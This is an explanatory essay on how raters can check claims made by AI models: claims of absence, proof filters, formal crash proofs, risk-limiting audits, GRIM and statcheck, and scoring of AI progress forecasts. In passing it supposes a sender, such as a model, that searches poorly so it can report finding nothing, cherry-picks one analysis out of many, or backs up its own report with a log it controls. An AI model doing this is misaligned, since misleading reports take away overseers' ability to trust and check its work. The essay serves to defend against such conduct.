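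Their method separates finding possible errors from checking them. One AI model, the proposer, reads the whole proof, then each half and each quarter, and lists anything that might be wrong. Another, the validator, takes one suspected error at a time and classifies it as imaginary, minor or serious enough to invalidate the proof. It repeats each judgment 16 times. The filter rejects the proof if the validator classifies any one error as serious often enough.

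This works because a specific objection is easier to judge than a whole proof. On research-level problems, a model that judged whole proofs ranked an invalid one as more suspect than a valid one 68% of the time. When it judged single suspected errors, it ranked a serious error above a harmless or imaginary one 90% of the time.

Nie and colleagues compared the filter with a simpler method in which the same model votes 16 times on the whole proof. The table shows the share of invalid proofs that would still reach an expert if each method could reject at most 5% of the valid ones.

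| Set of problems | Voting | Separate search and check | With a trained validator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam100 (university competition) | 61.6% | 29.6% | 10.4% |
| Hard2Verify (competition) | 30.8% | 15.3% | 16.8% |
| FirstProof-Eval (research) | 64.1% | 42.0% | 37.7% |

On average, separating the two tasks cut the number of invalid proofs for experts to review by 46%, and training the validator increased the reduction to 57%. Most of the benefit of training was on Putnam100, and the training data included other problems from the same competition. Training helped less on research problems and made the result slightly worse on Hard2Verify.

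Suppose that one proof in ten is valid. Without a filter, an expert reads ten proofs for each valid one. At the rates for research problems, voting lowers this number to about 7.1, separating the tasks to 5.0, and training the validator to 4.6. The expert still has to read every proof that passes the filter, because invalid proofs can pass too.

These figures are probably somewhat optimistic. Nie and colleagues used the known answers to find the cut-off that rejected the most invalid proofs within the 5% limit. With new problems, someone would have to estimate the cut-off from earlier ones and might lose more valid proofs. They also counted proofs rather than hours of expert work, and the invalid proofs that get past the filter may take an expert longest to refute. On the other hand, they deliberately used fairly weak models in these tests. With stronger models, the method found mistakes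 in all 11 of the mathematical papers from OpenAI that they checked. Experts confirmed the mistakes, though the papers' main conclusions held after corrections.

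## Claims that something does not exist or did not happen

Suppose the user asks about side effects, and the model answers that no trial has linked drug D to liver damage. The rater has no specific page to check. If the model had claimed that a trial did find a link, it could have cited that trial, and the rater would have had to read only one report. To confirm that no trial found a link, the rater seems to need to check every trial of drug D, including any the model has never encountered.

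This check can only refute the claim, whereas the multiplication test for 8051 can only confirm one. One trial that found liver damage would refute the claim, but ten trials that found none would leave it unsettled as long as there might be an eleventh.

A rater can easily confirm that page 6 doesn't mention the liver by reading the page. Confirming an absence is harder when there are more places to look, or when the rater can't tell whether the search has covered them all.

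### When "no" has no known short proof

Someone could in principle show that a graph has no three-colouring by checking every possible colouring, but a graph with 40 points has 3⁴⁰ of them, or about 12 billion billion. A computer that checked a billion a second would need nearly 400 years.

Some graphs can quickly be shown to need more than three colours. If four points are all joined to one another, each needs its own colour, so pointing to those four is enough. But this shortcut doesn't work for every graph that needs four colours. A ring of five points, each joined to a sixth in the middle, also needs four but contains no such group.

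Questions in NP have short certificates for "yes" answers, and questions in coNP have them for "no" answers. Nobody knows whether the two classes are the same, or therefore whether every absence of this kind has a short proof. Three-colouring is a test case because any question in NP can be translated into one about whether a graph can be three-coloured. If every graph that can't be three-coloured had a short proof of that fact, every "no" answer to a question in NP would have a short proof too.

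Most theorists expect that some of these absences have no short proof. Proving this would also show that P does not equal NP, meaning that computers cannot quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. If they could, a rater could solve the problem directly and confirm a "no" as easily as a "yes". Both questions are still open. They concern the hardest cases, and many individual absences do have short proofs.

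### What a failed search is worth

Outside mathematics, people usually support a claim of absence by saying that they looked. Bayes's theorem shows how much this should count. Let p be the probability that the thing exists before the search, and s the search's *power*, the probability that it would find the thing if it existed. If the search never reports something that isn't there, then

probability after finding nothing = p(1 − s) / (1 − ps)

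Suppose there is a 50% chance that a trial linking drug D to liver damage exists, and a search would find it 80% of the time if it exists. Finding nothing lowers the chance that it exists to 0.5 × 0.2 / 0.6, or about 17%. The table shows how strongly this result depends on how likely the search is to find an existing trial.

| Power of the search | Chance it exists, if 50% before | Chance it exists, if 90% before |
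|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 90% |
| 20% | 44% | 88% |
| 50% | 33% | 82% |
| 80% | 17% | 64% |
| 95% | 5% | 31% |
| 99% | 1% | 8% |

When a model writes "I found no evidence that drug D harms the liver", the rater can't tell how well it searched. The sentence would be equally true after an afternoon in three medical databases or after one web search with the drug's name misspelt. A sender who wants to report finding nothing even has a reason to search poorly, because a good search might find something. Without evidence that the search was likely to find signs of harm if they existed, the sentence only signals credibility.

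A second search helps only if it could find what the first one missed. If the trial exists and two independent searches each have an 80% chance of finding it, both will miss it 4% of the time. Two empty results would lower the chance that the trial exists from 50% to about 4%. If the second search uses the same words in the same database, the chance stays at 17%, where it was after the first search.

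One way to estimate a search's power is to try it on things known to exist. Suppose ten trials have linked similar drugs to liver damage, and the same method finds eight of them. Its power is probably near 80%, though with only ten trials it could easily be 50% or 95%. The estimate may also be too high, because known trials tend to be easier to find.

#### Search records

Medical researchers try to make their searches checkable in systematic reviews, which aim to find all the research on a question. They report the databases, dates and exact terms of their searches, how many papers they found and why they excluded some. A rater with three minutes can paste the search terms into one database to see whether a similar number of papers comes up, or notice that the terms leave out drug D's chemical name. An AI model could include the same kind of record with its answer.

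A record of a search only partly substitutes for proof. If the reviewers screened 1,400 summaries, a hurried rater has to trust that they recognised the relevant ones. A search of published papers also can't find unpublished trials. Trials with disappointing results are less likely to reach a journal, so the search is weakest for claims such as "no trial has found that drug D fails". Public trial registers help because investigators can register a trial before they know its results.

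### A disputed discovery

Scientists make a claim of absence whenever they call a finding new. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (September 2026) reported that AI agents had found a system no one had described before in the DNA of viruses that infect bacteria. The system consists of an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA, a partner gene, and a row of repeated DNA that resembles part of CRISPR, the bacterial system behind a widely used gene-editing tool.

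In *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown*, Constantin (2026) writes that the agents worked for 21.5 hours on a database of 1.9 billion protein clusters and filed 19 reports. The agent that noticed the repeats also counted them, compared them with known systems and searched the literature before filing its report.

A biologist can confirm that the repeats exist by looking at the right stretch of DNA. The preprint also claims that none of these systems has the *cas* genes that CRISPR systems carry nearby. This absence is fairly easy to check because the neighbouring DNA is short and biologists know what *cas* genes look like, so software can search all of it. The claim that nobody had noticed the system before is much harder to check, because it covers every unpublished thesis and laboratory notebook in the world.

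In October, CNN's *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (Hunt, 2026) reported a challenge to the discovery. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, said unpublished work there had described the same viral signatures. *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (Recul, 2026) quotes him as calling it "essentially the same finding". Mestre had kept drafts of the work on a private Claude account, but he does not allege that Anthropic deliberately took it. He thinks it more plausible that people and earlier knowledge guided the search more than "autonomous discovery" implies.

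A search of published papers can't find unpublished drafts, so an empty result makes it more likely that a finding exists only in such drafts. Suppose that before the search there was a 30% chance that someone had published the finding, a 20% chance that it existed only in unpublished drafts, and a 50% chance that nobody had it. If the search would find a published account 80% of the time, an empty result lowers the chance that the finding was published to about 8% and raises the chance that it exists only in unpublished drafts to about 26%.

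Whether Mestre's drafts could refute the claim therefore depends on its wording. They would not contradict the statement that no published paper had described the system, and the agent's search is evidence for that statement. But Anthropic said that Claude appeared to be the first to notice the repeats and the partner protein, and a single draft with a reliable earlier date could refute that. Recul noted in mid-October that outsiders could not yet compare Mestre's work with Anthropic's.

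### Absences that structure makes checkable

The way information is arranged sometimes lets a rater confirm an absence without searching. Suppose a rater is checking a model's claim that no doctor called Novak is on a medical register, which lists a million names in alphabetical order. The model's evidence is that entry 512,340 is Novacek and entry 512,341 is Novello. Novak would have to come between them, so the rater can confirm the absence by looking at those two entries.

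The rater has to trust that the register is complete and correctly sorted, and must see that the two entries are next to each other. Even then, the proof shows only that Novak is not in the register, so someone called Novak may still be practising without a licence.

The internet's address system uses the same method in a security extension called DNSSEC. A server can answer a request for a name that doesn't exist by returning a signed record of the two neighbouring names in the list. The signature lets the recipient check that the list's owner vouches that no names lie between them, even if the server is untrustworthy.

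Records can help readers check a claim that an event did not happen. Suppose an AI agent reports that it deleted no files. If the operating system logs every deletion and the agent can't alter the log, a search that finds no deletions is nearly conclusive. A log kept by the agent itself adds little evidence beyond the agent's own report.

#### Proving that a number has no divisors

The claim that 97 is prime is also a claim that something does not exist, namely a divisor from 2 to 96. A rater can check this by trying 2, 3, 5 and 7, but a prime with 100 digits has far too many possible divisors to try. In 1975 the computer scientist Vaughan Pratt showed that every prime has a short certificate proving that it is prime.

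For 97, the sender supplies the number 5 and the equation 96 = 2⁵ × 3. The rater raises 5 to the power 96, and to the powers 96/2 and 96/3, then divides each result by 97 and looks at the remainder:

- 5⁹⁶ leaves 1.
- 5⁴⁸ leaves 96.
- 5³² leaves 35.

Multiplying by 5 repeatedly and keeping only the remainder after dividing by 97 gives 5, 25, 28, 43 and so on until the sequence reaches 1 and repeats. Because 5⁹⁶ leaves 1, the length of this cycle must divide 96. If the length were less than 96, it would also divide 48 or 32, so 5⁴⁸ or 5³² would leave 1. Neither does, which is enough to show that the cycle has 96 steps and includes every number from 1 to 96.

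Suppose one of those numbers, d, were a divisor of 97 greater than 1. Once the sequence reached d, every later remainder would also be a multiple of d, because multiplying by 5 and subtracting 97s can't change that. But the sequence later reaches 1, which is not a multiple of d, so 97 has no such divisor.

For a larger prime, the rater also needs certificates for the prime factors in the equation, and then for the primes in those certificates, but Pratt proved that the whole chain stays short. The sender may have to work hard to find it. Letting the sender choose the test numbers would weaken a Miller–Rabin test, but letting the sender choose the number 5 doesn't weaken this proof, because no choice can make a composite number pass.

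### Proofs that certain crashes cannot happen

Programmers usually look for crashes by searching. In a method called fuzzing, software feeds a program huge numbers of generated inputs and watches what happens. One crash proves that there is a bug, but a million runs without a crash are only a failed search. If a crash requires four particular bytes at the start of the input, a random input has them about once in 4.3 billion tries, and a million random runs would find the crash only about 0.02% of the time. (Real fuzzers do better because they adapt their inputs to reach new parts of the code.)

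A proof can cover every input by using the structure of the program. Suppose a program copies its input into a space with room for 100 bytes. A counter starts at 0, and the program copies a byte and adds 1 to the counter only while the counter is below 100. The counter therefore never passes 100, and the program never writes outside the space, whatever the input is.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) presented proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, from a collaboration with the company Theorem. Claude wrote the proofs, and the kernel of Rocq, a proof checker similar to Lean, checked them.

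EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes how the team started from 239 existing fuzz tests and proved that each compiled test program exits normally, without a crash, memory error or failed internal check, for every input under 64 megabytes. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so fuzzing could never try them all.

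The proofs apply to single-threaded programs on a mathematical model of a RISC-V chip running Linux with a fixed amount of memory. They don't cover parts of a library that the tests never reach, or the different compiled program that runs on another type of chip. A library could also return a wrong answer without crashing. Proving that software does what it should is a bigger task. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) gives the example of seL4, the small core of an operating system. Experts took years to prove that its code does exactly what its specification requires for every input.

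Tolmach and Klaus also warn that when an AI model reads a program and writes its own mathematical description of it, the description may leave out the part with the bug. Anthropic's proofs largely avoid this problem because they are about the compiled programs themselves, though they still depend on an accurate model of the chip and of Linux.

A claim of absence can also be true only because nothing meets its conditions. In an example that Tolmach and Klaus take from another paper, an AI system had to formalise the incorrect step "3ˣ = 5, so 3ˣ⁺² = 51" (the correct value is 45). The system restricted x to whole numbers. No whole number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the step has no counterexample, and a proof checker will accept it. Similarly, if a specification accidentally ruled out every input, "no permitted input crashes the program" would be true of any program. A rater can guard against this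 by asking for one real input that the specification permits.

Anthropic has invited others to verify the results and is publishing proofs for the tests that needed no code changes. Anyone who can run Rocq can check these proofs. Claude also patched some bugs, and EconoTimes doesn't mention proofs for the patched code among the material for release, so outsiders may have to trust Anthropic about those.

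## Totals, statistics and forecasts

The claim that no trial has linked drug D to liver damage depends on every trial of the drug, so no single page can establish it. Many claims that contain a number have the same problem. Suppose the model makes three more claims about drug D:

- Danish pharmacies dispensed 61,480 packs of it last year.
- Patients in a small study rated their improvement 3.45 out of 5 on average.
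- It will be Denmark's most prescribed migraine drug by 2030.

The model could support each claim with an exact quote from a published report, and a rater could find the words within a minute. But the total is right only if thousands of pharmacy records are right and someone added them up correctly. The average also depends on choices of method, such as whether to count patients who stopped taking the drug. The forecast is about events that haven't happened, so a quote can show only that somebody made it.

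### Recomputing, spot checks and random samples

A rater who has the pharmacy records in a spreadsheet can recompute the total in seconds. This catches any mistake in the addition but none in the records. To find mistakes in the records, someone has to compare them with the original prescriptions, which would take far too long to do for every record.

A rater who knows how records go wrong may find errors quickly by checking those that look odd, such as a record of a village pharmacy dispensing 900 packs. But if ten hand-picked records are correct, the rater still can't say how many of the others are wrong. A sender who knows what raters look for can also make false records look ordinary.

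A random sample avoids both problems. If one record in ten is wrong, a random sample of 29 will include at least one wrong record 95% of the time. But a random sample will probably miss an error confined to a single record. If a typing mistake added 6,000 packs to one of 10,000 records, a sample of 29 would include that record only 0.3% of the time.

The rater can fix this by drawing packs instead of records. The rater numbers the packs from 1 to 61,480, draws 29 numbers and checks the records those packs belong to. The inflated record contains about a tenth of all the packs, so the sample will include it about 95% of the time. Financial auditors do the same with dollars. But the method can't find packs missing from the records, because they have no numbers to draw.

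### A risk-limiting election audit

Random samples work well for checking elections because no single ballot can contain a large error. A machine that reads a vote for the loser as a vote for the winner changes the margin by two votes, and no misreading changes it by more. *A Gentle Introduction to Risk-Limiting Audits* (Lindeman and Stark, 2012) describes how officials can check a result with such a sample. They draw paper ballots at random and read them by hand until the sample gives strong evidence that the reported winner won. If it never does, they count every ballot by hand, and that count replaces the machines' result.

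The *risk limit* is the largest chance that the audit will stop before a full count even though the reported winner lost. It applies whatever caused the wrong result, including fraud. The examples here use a risk limit of 10%.

Suppose the machines report that candidate A beat candidate B by 55% to 45%. In a *ballot-polling* audit, the auditors keep a running number T, which starts at 1. They multiply it by 1.08 for each vote for A and by 0.92 for each vote for B. They stop when T passes 9.9, and count all the ballots if it falls below 0.011.

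T is a likelihood ratio that compares a win for A with a tie. It takes A's share as 54% to allow for small errors in the reported 55%. A random ballot is for A with probability 0.54 if A won by that much and 0.50 if the candidates tied, so the ratio for a ballot for A is 0.54 / 0.50 = 1.08. For a ballot for B, it is 0.46 / 0.50 = 0.92. In a tie, both kinds of ballot are equally common, so the average value of T stays at 1 and T reaches 9.9 in at most about one audit in ten. If A really has 55%, T tends to grow by about half a per cent per ballot and passes 9.9 after 480 ballots on average.

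If A's true share is at least 54%, an audit of a correct result has at most a 1% chance of leading to a full count. Such a result therefore passes at least 99% of the time, compared with at most 10% for a wrong one, so a pass has a likelihood ratio of at least 9.9.

A *comparison* audit of the same election needs only 48 ballots, but the auditors must know how the machine read each ballot so they can compare its reading with their own. If A didn't really win, misread ballots must account for the whole ten-point margin. Each can change the margin by at most two votes, so at least one ballot in 20 must have been misread. The chance that 48 random ballots include none of these is 0.95⁴⁸, or about 8.5%. If the auditors find a vote for B that the machine gave to A, they have to check another 70 ballots.

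#### Why the margin matters more than the number of ballots

The table shows how many ballots each audit needs if the reported result is right. The figures for polling audits are averages, and those for comparison audits assume that the audit finds no errors.

| Winner's share | Margin | Ballot-polling audit | Comparison audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20 points | 120 | 24 |
| 55% | 10 points | 480 | 48 |
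| 52% | 4 points | 3,860 | 120 |

The number of ballots a polling audit needs to check hardly depends on how many people voted. Californians cast 13.7 million ballots in the 2008 presidential election, and Barack Obama reportedly received 61.1% of the vote. Lindeman and Stark calculate that a polling audit could have confirmed this win with about 97 ballots. If Obama had received 52%, the audit would have needed 3,860 ballots, less than 0.03% of those cast.

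If candidate A won 55% of the vote, a random ballot has a 55% chance of being for A whether 10,000 or 13.7 million ballots were cast, so it provides the same evidence in both cases. In a closer race, each ballot provides less evidence, because it would be almost as likely to be for A if the candidates had tied. Halving the margin from 20 points to 10 doubles the sample needed for a comparison audit and quadruples it for a polling audit.

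Padding a text with true statements makes a random check less likely to find a false one, because the text grows while the number of false statements can stay at two. Extra ballots don't weaken a random check of an election in this way, because the number of misread ballots needed for a given error grows with the total. A ten-point error in the margin requires misreading at least 5% of ballots, which is 500 in a town that casts 10,000 and 685,000 in a state that casts 13.7 million.

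The audit confirms that A won, but not that A received 55% of the vote. An estimate of A's share from 480 ballots would have a margin of error of about 4.5 percentage points, and reducing that to one point would take about 9,500 ballots. A rater should therefore check whether the claim is about the exact total or only about whether the total is above or below a threshold.

#### When the records are unreliable

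Officials in Merced County, California, used a comparison audit after a mayoral election in November 2011. The county's machines couldn't report how they had read each ballot, so a PhD student wrote software to read scanned images of all 7,120 ballots. The software's count gave the same winner as the county's, with a margin of 192 votes. The auditors then drew 198 paper ballots, and every one matched the software's reading.

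The check was also hard to rig. The county published the software's readings before the draw, so nobody could change them afterwards. Four people each supplied two digits of the starting number for the random draw, so any one of them could keep the others from fixing the sample. The draw has to come after the claim and be outside the sender's control, as with the test numbers for a prime.

The audit relies on the paper ballots being intact. If someone had replaced a thousand ballots for B with ballots for A before the audit, the auditors would have drawn from the altered pile and confirmed the wrong winner. Lindeman and Stark write that without good evidence that nobody has altered, added or lost ballots, an audit "might be mere theater". Someone therefore has to check how officials stored the ballots and whether the number in the boxes matches the number cast. Paperless voting machines can't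 be audited this way because they leave no ballots to draw.

The pharmacy total has the same weakness. If a rater compares the spreadsheet with a database that received the same false entries, every record will match.

### Averages and p-values that can't be right

Readers can sometimes show that a published statistic is wrong without seeing the underlying data. Suppose 25 patients each gave a whole-number rating from 1 to 5, and the published average is 3.45. The ratings must add up to a whole number, but a total of 86 gives an average of 3.44 and a total of 87 gives 3.48, so an average of 3.45 is impossible.

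The GRIM test, short for granularity-related inconsistency of means, checks whether a reported average is possible. *The GRIM Test* applied it to 260 recent articles in leading psychology journals. Only 71 reported results that the test could check. Of these, 36 appeared to contain at least one impossible average, and 16 appeared to contain several.

The test works best on small groups. With 25 ratings, an average given to two decimals can end in only 25 of the 100 possible pairs of digits, so the test would catch about three quarters of random mistakes. With 80 ratings it would catch a fifth, and with 100 or more it can't catch any.

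One rater may treat exact figures only as a sign of credibility, while another can use them to run this test. In the model's earlier answer, average migraine days fell from 8.13 to 5.04. If 40 patients each counted whole days for one month, a total of 325 days would give an average of 8.125, which rounds to 8.13. No total would give 5.04, because the nearest possible averages round to 5.03 and 5.05.

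A failed GRIM test may have an innocent explanation. If five of the 25 patients left the question blank, the other 20 could average exactly 3.45, from a total of 69. The report would then have the right average but the wrong number of patients. *Assumptions, Borderline Cases, and Misapplications of the GRIM Test in Forensic Metascience* (2026) collects cases in which people misapplied the test and lists its requirements, including whole-number data and a known sample size.

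A program called statcheck does a similar check on p-values. A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no real effect, and many researchers call a result statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05. Papers usually also print the numbers needed to calculate the p-value. Suppose a paper compares two groups of 15 patients and reports a test statistic of t = 1.90 with p = 0.04. The correct p-value for that statistic is about 0.07, so the result isn't significant by that standard.

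*The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985-2013)* used statcheck on more than 250,000 p-values from eight major journals. Half of the papers with p-values contained at least one that didn't match its test statistic. One in eight contained a mismatch that may have changed the conclusion.

These checks are becoming easier to run. The original statcheck reads results only if they follow a strict format, and people have had to run GRIM by hand. In a student thesis, Pleunes used AI models to extract the numbers for both. The AI version of statcheck found many more results than the original and was 97 to 99% accurate.

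Both checks can expose an error but can't confirm a result. A researcher who made up 25 ratings and averaged them correctly would pass GRIM, and one who made up a test statistic could easily calculate the matching p-value. A genuine study of badly chosen patients would pass too.

### One dataset and 29 answers

With the full data and the researchers' code, a rater can recompute the statistic exactly, but other reasonable methods might give a different result. In *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018) gave 29 teams the same football data and asked whether referees were more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned ones.

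The data covered 2,053 players from the top men's divisions of England, France, Germany and Spain, and every referee they had met in their careers. Two people rated skin tone from photographs, which were available for 1,586 of the players. Some referees give more red cards than others, defenders may get more than strikers, and some leagues may be stricter than others. The teams could choose which factors like these to adjust for, and they used 21 different combinations.

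The results were odds ratios, where 1 means no difference and 2 means that the odds of a red card are twice as high for players with the darkest skin as for those with the lightest. They ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31. Twenty teams found a statistically significant link between darker skin and red cards, and nine did not. The analysts' expertise, prior beliefs and ratings of one another's methods didn't readily explain why the results differed.

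Rerunning one team's code would confirm that its method gives its answer, but would not show that other methods give different ones. The analysts had no obvious reason to prefer a particular result, but a sender who had one could run all 29 analyses and report only the one that gave 2.93. Recomputing that analysis would turn up no errors. However, the teams agreed more than the range suggests, since all of the significant results were in the same direction. The analysts also couldn't tell from the data whether skin tone caused the referees' decisions.

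A sender can make the choice of method easier to check by reporting the results of many methods. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *How Researchers Can Find Different Results Using the Same Data*, Silberzahn and colleagues recommend this to researchers who can't recruit dozens of teams. A computer program can run every defensible analysis and show how much the results vary, although someone still has to decide which analyses are defensible. For a trial, a rater can also check a public register to see which measure the investigators chose before they had results.

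New data can sometimes show which method is better. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, publishes a statistic called the *time horizon*. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 80% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that the model is predicted to complete 80% of the time. METR estimates it by fitting a curve to the model's results on software tasks.

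Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 AI models with a more flexible curve and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Increasing a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Fithian compared the methods using scoring rules, which people also use to judge forecasts, and the more flexible curve better predicted results that hadn't been part of the calculation.

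### Scoring a forecaster

If a forecaster gives drug D an 80% chance of approval and regulators reject it, the forecast may still have been a good one, because 80% forecasts should fail one time in five. A scoring rule gives each forecast a number of points, which a rater can average over many forecasts. The most common is the Brier score:

score = (forecast probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

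The Brier score is *proper*, which means that forecasters get their best (lowest) expected score by reporting what they believe. Suppose a forecaster thinks approval has a 70% chance. Reporting 70% gives an expected score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7², or 0.21. Reporting 90% would raise it to 0.25, and reporting 100% would raise it to 0.30. If the errors weren't squared, the expected score would be 0.42 for reporting 70% and 0.30 for reporting 100%, so forecasters would do better by exaggerating.

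Scores are comparable only if the forecasters answered the same questions, because anyone can get an almost perfect score by forecasting only near-certain events, such as the sun rising.

#### How many forecasts a track record needs

A rater who defers to a forecaster's track record needs a long one. Suppose one forecaster answers 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly and another answers 70% of similar questions correctly. The better forecaster is only 1.3 times as likely as the other to get exactly eight out of ten right, but about 13 times as likely to get exactly 80 out of 100 right.

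Even 100 forecasts leave some doubt. If a rater accepts anyone with at least 76 right answers, the better forecaster will pass about 87% of the time and the other about 11%. A person who makes ten forecasts a year would need a decade to make 100. An AI model could answer 100 questions in an hour, but the rater would have to wait for the outcomes. Using old questions avoids the wait, but the model may have learned the answers in training.

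This calculation also assumes that the forecasts succeed or fail independently. A hundred forecasts about AI in 2026 may all be too low if progress speeds up, so they provide much less evidence than a hundred forecasts about unrelated subjects.

#### Consistency checks

A rater can check immediately whether a set of forecasts is consistent. Suppose a model gives drug D a 40% chance of approval by the end of 2028 and a 30% chance by the end of 2030. At least one figure must be wrong, because any approval by 2028 is also an approval by 2030.

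Someone who bet at those odds would be certain to lose money. They would buy a ticket for 40 cents that pays a dollar if approval comes by 2028, and sell a ticket for 30 cents that pays a dollar if it comes by 2030. If approval comes by 2028, the two payouts cancel out and they lose 10 cents. They also lose 10 cents if approval has not come by the end of 2030, and $1.10 if it comes in 2029 or 2030.

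This is another one-sided check. A forecaster who gives a 1% chance by 2028 and a 2% chance by 2030 is consistent but could be badly wrong about the drug.

### Two forecasts of AI progress

Two forecasts from 2026 seem to disagree by more than 20 years about when AI will match or surpass people at most intellectual work. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, the latest forecast from the AI Futures Project, which is known for the scenario *AI 2027*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predict that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027. They mean AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. That forecast was published in November. The other, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), was published in June and summarises a survey of AI experts, members of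 the public and superforecasters, who are people with excellent records on earlier forecasting questions.

| | Lifland and colleagues | Forecasting Research Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Milestone closest to the other forecast | AI that is better than top experts at virtually all tasks | AI that beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost |
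| Forecast | 35–65% chance before 2028 | Median of 2050 (experts) or 2047 (superforecasters) |
| Conditions | No substantial deliberate slowdown | A majority of the panel agrees before 2100 that the milestone has been reached |
| What a rater can check today | Definitions, arithmetic, earlier forecasts, and a small part of the main evidence | Definitions, arithmetic, the wording of the questions, and short-term forecasts |
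| What must wait | Whether the AI arrives by the end of 2027 | Whether and when the panel agrees |

#### What the milestones and dates mean

The dates aren't directly comparable, because the milestones differ. An AI system could replace AI researchers years before it could replace accountants or lawyers. It could also meet the institute's standard of ability but be too expensive to qualify. Confusingly, a footnote in the institute's article defines its milestone by top human performance instead of the 90th percentile.

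The forecasts are still inconsistent after allowing for this. The experts gave a median probability of 80% that the panel will agree before 2100, and their median date of 2050 assumes that it will. The overall chance by 2050 is therefore roughly 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. The experts also gave a 25% chance by 2039 under the same assumption, or about 20% overall. AI that outperforms top experts at virtually everything would probably meet the institute's standard within a few years, once it became cheap enough. A 35% chance of such AI before 2028 is therefore hard to reconcile with a 20% chance of the institute's milestone by 2039.

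A rater should also read the questions that forecasters answered. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) criticised an earlier round of the same survey. That round asked what percentage of the panel would eventually choose each of three descriptions of AI progress, but the institute reported the answers as the probabilities of those descriptions. A forecaster who was certain that 60% of the panel would choose "slow progress" would have appeared to give slow progress a 60% probability.

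#### Evidence and track records

The main evidence for the November forecast is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and that perhaps 80% of the acceleration came from AI. Lifland and colleagues conclude that AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. A rater can roughly reproduce this figure, because 2 to the power 0.8 is 1.74. But METR wouldn't be surprised by a total speed-up between 1.3 and 3, and the same calculation gives a speed-up from AI between 1.2 and 2.4 for that range.

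The rater can only partly check the estimate itself. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so for outsiders METR's conclusion is largely a credibility signal. The panel answered in April and May, months before METR published that conclusion.

The AI Futures Project's earlier forecasts are easier to check. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress was about 65% as fast as in their scenario, an estimate they later revised to about 75%. For example, they had forecast a score of 85% on a coding benchmark by mid-2025, and the best score was 74.5%. They graded their own forecasts, but they published every prediction and outcome in a spreadsheet, so anyone can check the grades.

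In August 2026, even under its most aggressive model, the group put the chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 or more in November at less than 4%. If METR's estimate is right, the group overestimated the pace of AI in 2025 and underestimated it for late 2026. The record is too short, and its forecasts too closely related, to show how reliable the group is.

Forecasts can also go out of date quickly. Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could replace a company's programmers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 within three months, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). An accurate quote from the older forecast would misrepresent what Kokotajlo now believes.

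#### Short-term forecasts and broken yardsticks

The institute also asked for a short-term forecast of the longest 80% time horizon that any AI model would reach by the end of 2026. The median was 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey began, but on 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a measurement of 3 hours and 6 minutes. Because a record can only rise, the public's median was already too low, and the experts' median was only 18 minutes above the new record with more than seven months left. This suggests that the panel underestimated short-term progress, but one question is weak evidence about the accuracy of its forecast for 2050.

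A precise forecast can become hard to score if the measurement it depends on becomes unreliable. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast that the longest 50% time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that by March a new model had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. But METR had too few long tasks to measure this precisely, and the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, wider than the range between Cotra's two percentiles. METR now warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) described the abilities that matter for AI research as increasingly hard to measure.

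Forecasts in words can be just as hard to settle. Cotra had also predicted that AI wouldn't be able to get a paper into a top mathematics journal in 2026. After a wave of AI proofs, Cotra assumed the prediction had clearly failed, but found the outcome more ambiguous on a closer look, according to a later post on Planned Obsolescence (2026).

It may still be unclear at the end of 2027 whether the AI Futures Project's forecast was right. Whether a superhuman AI researcher exists depends on which team a company would rather have, and outsiders can't observe that preference. They may have to infer it from hiring, the pace of new models, or reports by evaluators with access to the company.
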